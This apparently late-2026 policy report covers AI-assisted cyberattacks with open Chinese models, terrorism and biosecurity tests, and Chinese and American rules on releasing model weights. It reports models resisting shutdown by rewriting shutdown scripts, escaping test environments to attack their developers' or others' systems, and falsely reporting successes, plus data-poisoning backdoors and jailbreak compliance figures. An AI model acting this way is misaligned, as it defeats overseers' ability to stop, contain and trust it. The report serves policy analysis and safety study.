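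In one session, the user asked for a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong, in southern China. Lee notes in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) that the user had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

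Police formally opened their investigation on 6 October and soon expanded the team from 28 people to 43, according to *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists* (Jhoo, 2026). They had identified 28 internet addresses connected to the attacks, most of which hid the attacker's real location, but did not know whether the attacker was one person or a group. A week later the regulator was still investigating whether the same attackers had hit all 16 firms, so CrowdStrike's findings about the models may not apply to every breach.

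The attacker's motive is also uncertain. The questions about selling data suggest that the attacker wanted money, but the recovered records contain no specific plan for making it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer.

It is also hard to say how much the AI added. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told reporters that AI let one person attack many targets in a very short time. But many of the targets were poorly defended. When regulators inspected 555 financial firms, they found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. A skilled person without AI could probably have broken into some of these firms, though perhaps not as many in two weeks.

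### Other AI-assisted cyberattacks

Nine days after ARTEX's developer withdrew it, a second, more sophisticated group began a campaign with the tool. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes it to Vapor Panda, the firm's name for a hacking group based in China. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) describes the group as state-sponsored. Its targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations.

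Vapor Panda ran ARTEX on DeepSeek and on a commercial subscription model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator supervised the agents and stepped in to direct them. The evidence comes only from CrowdStrike. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike nor BleepingComputer cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

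In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates in UK AISI's July tests, these would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, though Vapor Panda may have used a different DeepSeek model at a different price. A state can afford either sum, but for a criminal attacking hundreds of small businesses, the difference could decide whether the campaign is worth running.

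Official reports describe a wider increase but contain less about the models. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The account does not establish how much of the rise came from each. Resold access lets people use a closed model without passing the developer's identity checks.

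The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not a new type of attack. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. South Korea's inspection results are consistent with that.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the figure counts all unauthorised access, so it can't be used to compare models or even to count AI-assisted attacks.

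On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026). "AI-enabled" covers both open and closed models, so the warning is evidence of a growing threat but doesn't show which models the attackers used.

### Misuse of closed American models

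People have also carried out serious attacks with closed American models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation much like Vapor Panda's. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

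Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in that campaign, while people made the main decisions. Claude also sometimes reported successes it hadn't had, which slowed the attackers. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected. Its safeguards had failed to prevent the misuse, but the company could see what was happening and cut off access because the model ran on its service.

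The evidence from 2026 also includes closed models. The Korean attacker used Grok, and Vapor Panda used an unidentified commercial model alongside DeepSeek. Some of the resold access that the British centre described was presumably to closed models, since people have little reason to buy illicit access to a model they can download.

The 2025 espionage campaign and Vapor Panda's are weak evidence that Chinese state hackers have moved from Claude to DeepSeek. They are only two campaigns, probably by different groups, and Vapor Panda's still relied partly on a commercial model. Such a move would make sense, however, given the bans and DeepSeek's price.

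### Who can see misuse

The public record depends heavily on who can notice misuse. A closed model's developer can examine the requests it receives and publish what it finds, but nobody can do this for an open model run on a private computer. A company that hosts an open model could, but it might not look for misuse or report it publicly.

CrowdStrike could identify DeepSeek in both ARTEX campaigns because the attackers were careless. The Korean attacker left folders open, and Vapor Panda's control server intermittently exposed its agents' transcripts. More careful attackers using the same models would have left far less evidence.

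The South Korean security company Genians found several signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky had used and experimented with local language models, which run on the group's own machines. No AI company could have detected that use from its account logs.

A simple calculation shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose investigators identify the model in half of all attacks that use closed models but in only 5 percent of those that use open ones. If the public record contains 90 closed-model attacks and 10 open-model attacks, the estimated true numbers are:

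- Closed: 90 / 0.5 = 180
- Open: 10 / 0.05 = 200

Open models would make up 10 percent of the recorded attacks but 53 percent of the real ones. All these inputs are invented, because nobody knows the actual detection rates. If the rates were equal, the recorded share would be correct.

Other biases may work in the opposite direction. Closed developers choose which cases to publish and miss some misuse of their services, especially through resellers. Western security firms and journalists may also pay more attention to attacks that involve Chinese tools, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. Still, the difference in visibility is probably the largest bias, because it affects every attacker who uses a private copy of a model.

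### Terrorism

Terrorists and other violent attackers have used AI in real plots. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, keeps a list of cases in which attackers or plotters used AI for operational help. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30 cases involving at least 11 AI tools, and had linked them to more than 70 deaths. The attackers who caused these deaths had some help from AI, but many of the attacks might have happened without it.

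In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. US prosecutors later said that records from an AI chat app showed him researching explosives. Investigators could find those records because the app had kept them. Someone who ran a model offline could delete the conversation, so AI misuse can be hard to detect in terrorism cases too. Prosecutions also come months or years after the events, so current cases mostly reflect older models.

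Tests provide more evidence about what models will do. Tech Against Terrorism's 2026 pilot benchmark graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The models came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each test was a single written request and answer, with no jailbreak or follow-up, so a persistent user would probably get more help than the pilot found.

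About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. They answered another 15 percent after warning that the request was dangerous, and a careless grader might count those answers as refusals.

Models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42 percent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. CAISI saw a similar weakness in GLM-5.2's response to cyber requests. Compliance also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with agents and autonomous operations.

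The ranking showed no clear split between open and closed models or between countries. Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind. However, two open models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests after other people had removed their safeguards. A good score for an open model therefore applies only to the version its developer released.

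The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has identified, so the rankings could change in a fuller test. It also can't show how often terrorists choose these models.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that AI will make terrorists more efficient but won't transform what they can do. They point out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. One reply is that an open model without safeguards fits this description fairly well, and that using one creates no account records.

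That reply is convincing for small models, which run on a home computer, but less so for the most capable ones. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on hardware an ordinary person owns. A terrorist could use such a model only through a host, which would see the requests. The danger would be greater if a host offered a version without safeguards and didn't monitor its customers.

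### Biological and chemical weapons

Nearly all the public evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes from tests and forecasts. In the terrorism pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond readily available public information. Nine gave accurate, usable instructions, but the examples Tech Against Terrorism describes concern explosives, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the models could help someone make a pathogen.

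Neither CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 nor FAR.AI's biology test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro measured whether a person with the model's answers could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks resembling steps in virus research. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the rest had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with about 7 percent of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences could have been due to chance.

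This is good evidence that a chatbot's answers don't easily turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. It is less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

Companies have been more cautious than the trial might suggest. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. SaferAI has since judged that GLM-5.2, an open model released more than a year after Opus 4, is only a few months behind the frontier in biology. Open models have therefore probably reached the level at which Anthropic thought stronger protections were needed, and anyone can run them without such protections. But Anthropic acted as a precaution, so reaching that level doesn't show that a model would enable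 an attack.

*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4 percent if governments also required screening of DNA orders and developers protected their models well.

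The fivefold increase is a judgement about an event with almost no precedent, so it deserves much less confidence than a count of breaches. The 0.4 percent figure is also hard to apply to open models, because it depends on safeguards that users can't easily remove.

### The share of harm from permissive foreign models

Attackers have used Chinese models in real intrusions, so American officials' concern about these models no longer rests only on laboratory tests. DeepSeek was the main model behind ARTEX in South Korea and one of two in Vapor Panda's campaign. GLM-5.3 was used in the Korean attacks within about two months of its announcement.

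No one can calculate from this record what share of harm such models cause. That would require counting AI-assisted attacks and identifying the model used in each. The British report comes closest, but it combines cheap open models, which could come from any country, with resold access to models that may be closed and American. The evidence is even thinner for terrorism, where the public totals don't separate open models from closed ones.

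Knowing which model an attacker used would not show what would have happened without it. The Korean attacker already had access to Grok, so the same breaches might have happened without DeepSeek, at a higher price. But if Grok would have refused the work that DeepSeek did, much of the damage would be due to DeepSeek's permissiveness.

Session records could help distinguish these possibilities. If an attacker tried a closed model, got a refusal and then completed the same step with an open one, that would be direct evidence of harm from a permissive model. CrowdStrike recovered session records from both ARTEX campaigns, so it may already be able to look for such cases.

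## How China governs the models its companies release

DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose models the attacker used against South Korean banks, are subject to Chinese law, which has included detailed rules on AI since 2023. The government wrote these rules mainly to control the content AI services provide to the public inside China, and they have little effect on a model that someone has downloaded abroad.

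### What the binding rules cover

The central regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. It applies to companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. These companies must keep their services from generating prohibited content, including anything that threatens state power. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Since September 2025, AI services have had to label what they generate with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file.

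The Interim Measures don't cover a company that develops a model but offers no service to the Chinese public. Uploading weights for people in other countries therefore doesn't appear to fall under the Measures, and a firm in Munich that runs the downloaded model has no duties under them. The Measures do apply to foreign services offered in China, and the CAC can have those services blocked if they don't comply.

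The rules affect foreign users indirectly, because developers often use the same weights for a Chinese chatbot and an open release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that some political discipline is built into the weights of Chinese models, which probably helps explain why copies running abroad still refuse requests about Chinese politics. The law has put much less pressure on developers to stop their models from helping with weapons than to control political content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, write that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

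Regulators have since turned to AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines that call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

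### AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

China has so far relied mostly on guidance to address severe risks. Two bodies under the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, released AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. Experts from universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, helped write it. Framework 2.0 lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

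Sheehan and Singer describe the document as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The two main problems it identifies are that a flaw in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". But its proposed countermeasure is only to assess more carefully how flaws spread. That might protect a company that builds on a flawed model, but it would not stop criminals from retraining a sound one.

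The drafters go further on weapons, warning that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. They recommend keeping sensitive data on these subjects out of training. This suits open models better than most safeguards do, because someone who strips out a model's refusals can get at what it learned but would still have to teach it the missing material. The drafters also worry about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question. Removing documents from the training data doesn't stop software from supplying them this way.

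The 2024 version of the framework included a scenario in which a future AI escapes human control, copies itself and seeks power. The 2025 version adds that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. The proposed remedies include circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. Whoever operates a system can install these controls, but DeepSeek can't use them to stop a copy of its model running on somebody else's computer.

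Framework 2.0 is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first version appeared, and some of the labelling standards were in force within about a year. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale.

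### Beijing's choice between spreading models and controlling them

Since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, observers have speculated that Beijing will eventually force Chinese developers to close their models. Xi Jinping seemed to reject the idea in July 2026, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must encourage open source and openness. Some listeners took this to mean that China had decided to keep publishing weights whatever the risk.

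Webster thinks they misread it. Xi went on to say that AI must be secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both open models and control over them, and hasn't decided what to do when the two conflict. This seems right, since Xi gave no rule for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

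Open release benefits China in several ways. Foreign companies build Chinese technology into their products and may buy Chinese cloud services. Chinese start-ups attract attention, investors and staff. A company short of chips can let others run its model instead of serving every user itself, and cheap open models make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Stanford HAI concluded that state support had played a substantial role in the growth of Chinese open models but might not continue.

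Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end that support. The most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who wanted to use one to mobilise people in China would still have to reach them through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to end it. Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by legal or other means, so he infers that officials did not find the risk unacceptable.

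Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, thinks a crackdown is a real possibility. He told Shen (2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*) that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may conclude, as the United States did, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

That condition has since been partly met. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks, and Moonshot published its weights anyway. When Webster wrote in August, the best Chinese models were clearly behind at hacking, which made it easier for Beijing to tolerate their release. If officials were waiting for open models to reach that level, they either haven't reacted yet or don't consider that level dangerous enough to act on.

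Chinese officials worry about AI hacking, but in public they have mostly associated it with the United States. In September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers present open models as part of the defence, because security teams can inspect them and run them locally. If someone used a Chinese open model in a major attack on a Chinese bank or power company, that would test the developers' argument, and would probably do more than any foreign complaint to change Chinese officials' minds.

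The new restrictions in December 2026 came from the companies. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Liu Wei of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who called the restrictions self-initiated and "not an abandonment of open sourcing, but stricter release thresholds for frontier systems". Officials may have privately encouraged the companies, which for now set their own thresholds.

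### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published the most detailed of these thresholds on 3 December, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. A year earlier, it had apparently released V3.2 without testing its safety first, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, but its most capable models must now meet extra conditions before it publishes them.

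Each assessment covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale
- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself

程 (2026) explains in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that in every area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the risk acceptable. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to.

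DeepSeek then decides separately whether to offer the model through its own service and whether to publish the weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a model approved for the website may still be rejected for download. Before publishing weights, the company tests the model in all four areas without the filters used in its online service. This is a sensible minimum, but OpenAI went further with gpt-oss by also testing a version it had fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

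DeepSeek decides how strict to be by comparing the candidate model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each area, so a model could be at the lowest level for chemistry and the highest for hacking.

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
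| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after mitigation. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises measures that still work after release, which favours changes to the model itself over filters.

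The company borrowed its categories of red lines from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, written by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The first version, from July 2025, combined red lines with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a red line means suspending development or deployment.

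DeepSeek's evaluators must record how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the model adds to the risk, by itself and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. It will publish a model card (a standard description of the model) with each release, summarising the test results and the reasons for releasing the model.

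Outsiders will find DeepSeek's most important judgement, its assessment of the safety margin, hard to check. The company relies on expert opinion instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews points out that it hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of the margin. Readers of the model card may learn that a margin exists but not how large it is.

### What happens as the benchmark rises

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so the same model can need strict review in one month and only a standard assessment a few months later. Suppose a model scores 60 on some measure of hacking ability, and the best models available change as follows (the scores are invented):

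| Month | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Level of the model that scores 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 55 | L3 |
| March | 40 | 75 | L2 |
| August | 65 | 90 | L1 |

The model drops to L2 when a closed model surpasses it and to L1 when an open-weight model does, even though the model is no safer in August than it was in January. An ability therefore stays at L2 for the length of the capability lag between closed and open-weight models, which has recently been several months.

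This has arguably happened already. A model with the hacking skill of Claude Mythos 5 would probably have counted as L3 in June 2026, when no closed model was more capable. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 and OpenAI's newest models had passed it. If DeepSeek now finished a model slightly weaker than Kimi at hacking, that model would count as L1.

The marginal-risk argument supports such a rule. Once anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, strict review of a weaker new model takes time and prevents almost no harm, at least if that model offers nothing that Kimi lacks.

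A weaker model can still add risk if it is much cheaper or runs on smaller machines. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost far less to run than GLM-5.2 in UK AISI's July tests, a difference that comparing ability alone would not show. DeepSeek could consider running cost when it estimates a model's marginal contribution, but it would have to look for such a difference in a model that it classes as ordinary under its own levels.

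The rule also has a weakness because DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis for L2 and L3 but not for L1. If a careless company published a model beyond one of DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek's next model could be beyond the same line and still count as L1, as long as it was slightly weaker than the published one. The general ban on releases with unacceptable risk or the requirement to record cumulative risk might catch such a model. That depends on whether DeepSeek's evaluators measure risk against a fixed baseline or only against the best model already available for download.

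The effect of such a policy also depends on how many developers adopt similar rules. Publishing an L1 model never raises the benchmark, because an L1 model is by definition weaker than the best one already available. If every developer of open models followed DeepSeek's policy, the benchmark could rise only through L2 and L3 releases, each of which would have passed a red-line analysis. At present, a single developer without such a policy, in any country, can permanently raise the benchmark for everyone else.

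### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to test the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Concordia published the results a week before DeepSeek announced its policy. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two sides agreed the fee in advance. Concordia still depends on developers for this kind of work, but its findings were unflattering enough to suggest that it reported them freely.

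Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in every area tested. It could help a person find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks and might help with laboratory troubleshooting, although Concordia's summary describes no trial with people doing laboratory work.

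Under DeepSeek's new policy, these results would probably make the model L1 throughout. But Concordia found that tailored jailbreaks cut the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, the filters around the model, restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With them, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. Someone who runs the downloaded weights without filters gets none of that improvement. Concordia warns that lower dangerous capabilities don't necessarily mean lower risk in deployment, and DeepSeek's levels don't capture this because they measure ability.

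The most widely reported result concerned loss of control. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases when tested without guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Concordia advises caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test, so it might behave better or worse in real use.

Concordia tested the model through an online connection and did not examine the weights directly. It published its findings about three months after the date in the model's name. By then the findings could improve only the next version and the filters that hosts add.

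### What MiniMax held back

In early December, MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, through its own services. It plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026).

During training and testing, M4 broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code and wrote fixes for them. It linked several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. These are MiniMax's own findings, as Ma reports them. A company launching a product has some reason to advertise its power, but it would be odd for it to invent an attack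 on its own systems.

MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version. The company ranks M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models but acknowledges a considerable gap to the most advanced foreign ones (Antipov, 2026, *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*). Under DeepSeek's policy, such a model would probably be L2.

It is unclear whether the restriction will still work after the weights are released. Users could train away refusals, but they would find it harder to rebuild a skill that MiniMax had removed. Removing a skill may also be difficult, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still strong at network attacks after the company had cut hacking data.

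MiniMax will offer the restricted abilities separately to a few approved research institutions inside China. Anthropic similarly gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, most of them American. In both cases, organisations in the developer's own country get the most help with finding and fixing flaws. If other Chinese companies do the same, foreign users could keep receiving open models while the strongest cyber abilities stay in China.

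### How the Chinese policies compare with American ones

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, and for some threats they compare those capabilities with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or the AI models of 2023. DeepSeek starts from what other developers have released and uses red lines as a further check. OpenAI and Google also consider the risk from competitors' models when they assess their own, which makes the difference smaller. But an American company has to argue that a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards, whereas DeepSeek's levels adjust automatically to such releases.

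DeepSeek is stricter in one respect, since its policy treats publishing weights as a separate decision with its own tests. This separation matters less to companies that seldom publish weights.

The American companies have had more experience with outside review. UK AISI has repeatedly tested their leading models, sometimes with the companies' cooperation. DeepSeek's commission to Concordia and MiniMax's promised evaluation are a start, and MiniMax's order of events is the right one for open weights. Chinese standards allow but don't require developers to commission such assessments, according to The Straits Times. In both countries, the company's own staff or leadership normally decides whether to release a model, and outside testers can't veto the release.

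Enforcement is weak in both countries because companies write their own policies and can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. 刘 doubts that voluntary commitments will hold when safety conflicts with profit. The best evidence that a company takes safety seriously is a delay that goes against its own interests. By that measure, the American companies were ahead in late 2026. OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Z.ai had held back weights for two weeks, and MiniMax was planning to wait somewhat longer. DeepSeek's policy was only days old and had not yet been tested on a model that the company badly wanted to publish.

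China has a quick way to make such policies compulsory. TC260 could turn DeepSeek's conditions into a national standard, much as it did with labelling, and the CAC could require developers to meet it before they publish weights. But if the standard kept DeepSeek's relative levels, a foreign developer's release could still lower the requirements for every company in China.

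## What the United States and Europe can do alone

The United States and the European Union can regulate what companies sell, host and buy on their own territory, and they can pay for better defences, but they can't order DeepSeek or MiniMax to keep a model's weights private. In 2026 the American government used its strongest powers on closed American models, which were already among the hardest to misuse.

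### The gap in American policy

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for government review of the most capable models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, recounts these steps and concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

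Export controls normally stop technology from leaving the country, but American law can also treat giving a foreigner access to it as an export. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the export rules don't suit this purpose well. A control category for model weights would have suited it better, but the administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created one in May 2025. Even that rule exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

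Chinese weights pose the opposite problem because they come into the country. During the June controls, a bank in Frankfurt could not use Fable 5 to look for flaws in its own software but could still download any open Chinese model.

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but has not published it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review, and the text rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. That wording might still allow the government to examine an American open model before its weights are released. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to outsiders. The framework therefore most likely exempts open models, but few people have seen the text.

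The framework could never have done much about Chinese models, open or closed, because it depends on companies wanting good relations with the White House, and Moonshot has little to gain from them. The exemption matters more for American open models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got out of a test environment and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exemption, Muse Spark 1.2 would get less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could never withdraw 1.2 after publishing its weights.

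The White House accord of 29 September doesn't reach foreign developers either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all American. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord may have some effect on American open models, because Meta and Nvidia publish weights and the controls begin during training, but neither company can monitor copies running on other people's computers.

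### Restrictions on buyers

The fullest list of further measures comes from the House committees on Homeland Security and on the Chinese Communist Party, which spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. Their report of 20 November 2026 makes 12 recommendations and uses Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, as case studies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed parts of the report and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken a law.

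A ban on government use is the simplest measure. Virginia, Texas and New York have adopted such bans, and members of Congress have proposed two federal ones, as Fedasiuk describes. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would cover federal employees' equipment, and the No Adversarial AI Act would cover all federal agency operations. A ban can keep officials' documents off servers in China and keep agencies from relying on a model with a hidden flaw. It has no effect on private companies or on anyone who wants to use a permissive model to commit a crime.

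Procurement rules extend the ban to companies that sell to the government. The House committees want to keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Fedasiuk proposes a narrower rule barring contractors from using models that process data on servers in adversary countries. Under that rule, a contractor could not send code to DeepSeek's own service but could run a downloaded copy on a machine in Virginia.

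The choice between the two rules depends on how likely a model is to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers and that ordinary tests may never find. Fedasiuk cites research showing that 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. This is some reason not to use an untrusted developer's model to control a power station. It is also a reason for caution about American models, since a hostile government could put 250 such documents on the public web for any developer to collect.

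Buyers can follow a rule about a model's origin only if they know the origin. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and that this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. The committees therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Fedasiuk suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could also require AI services to disclose where they process and store users' data.

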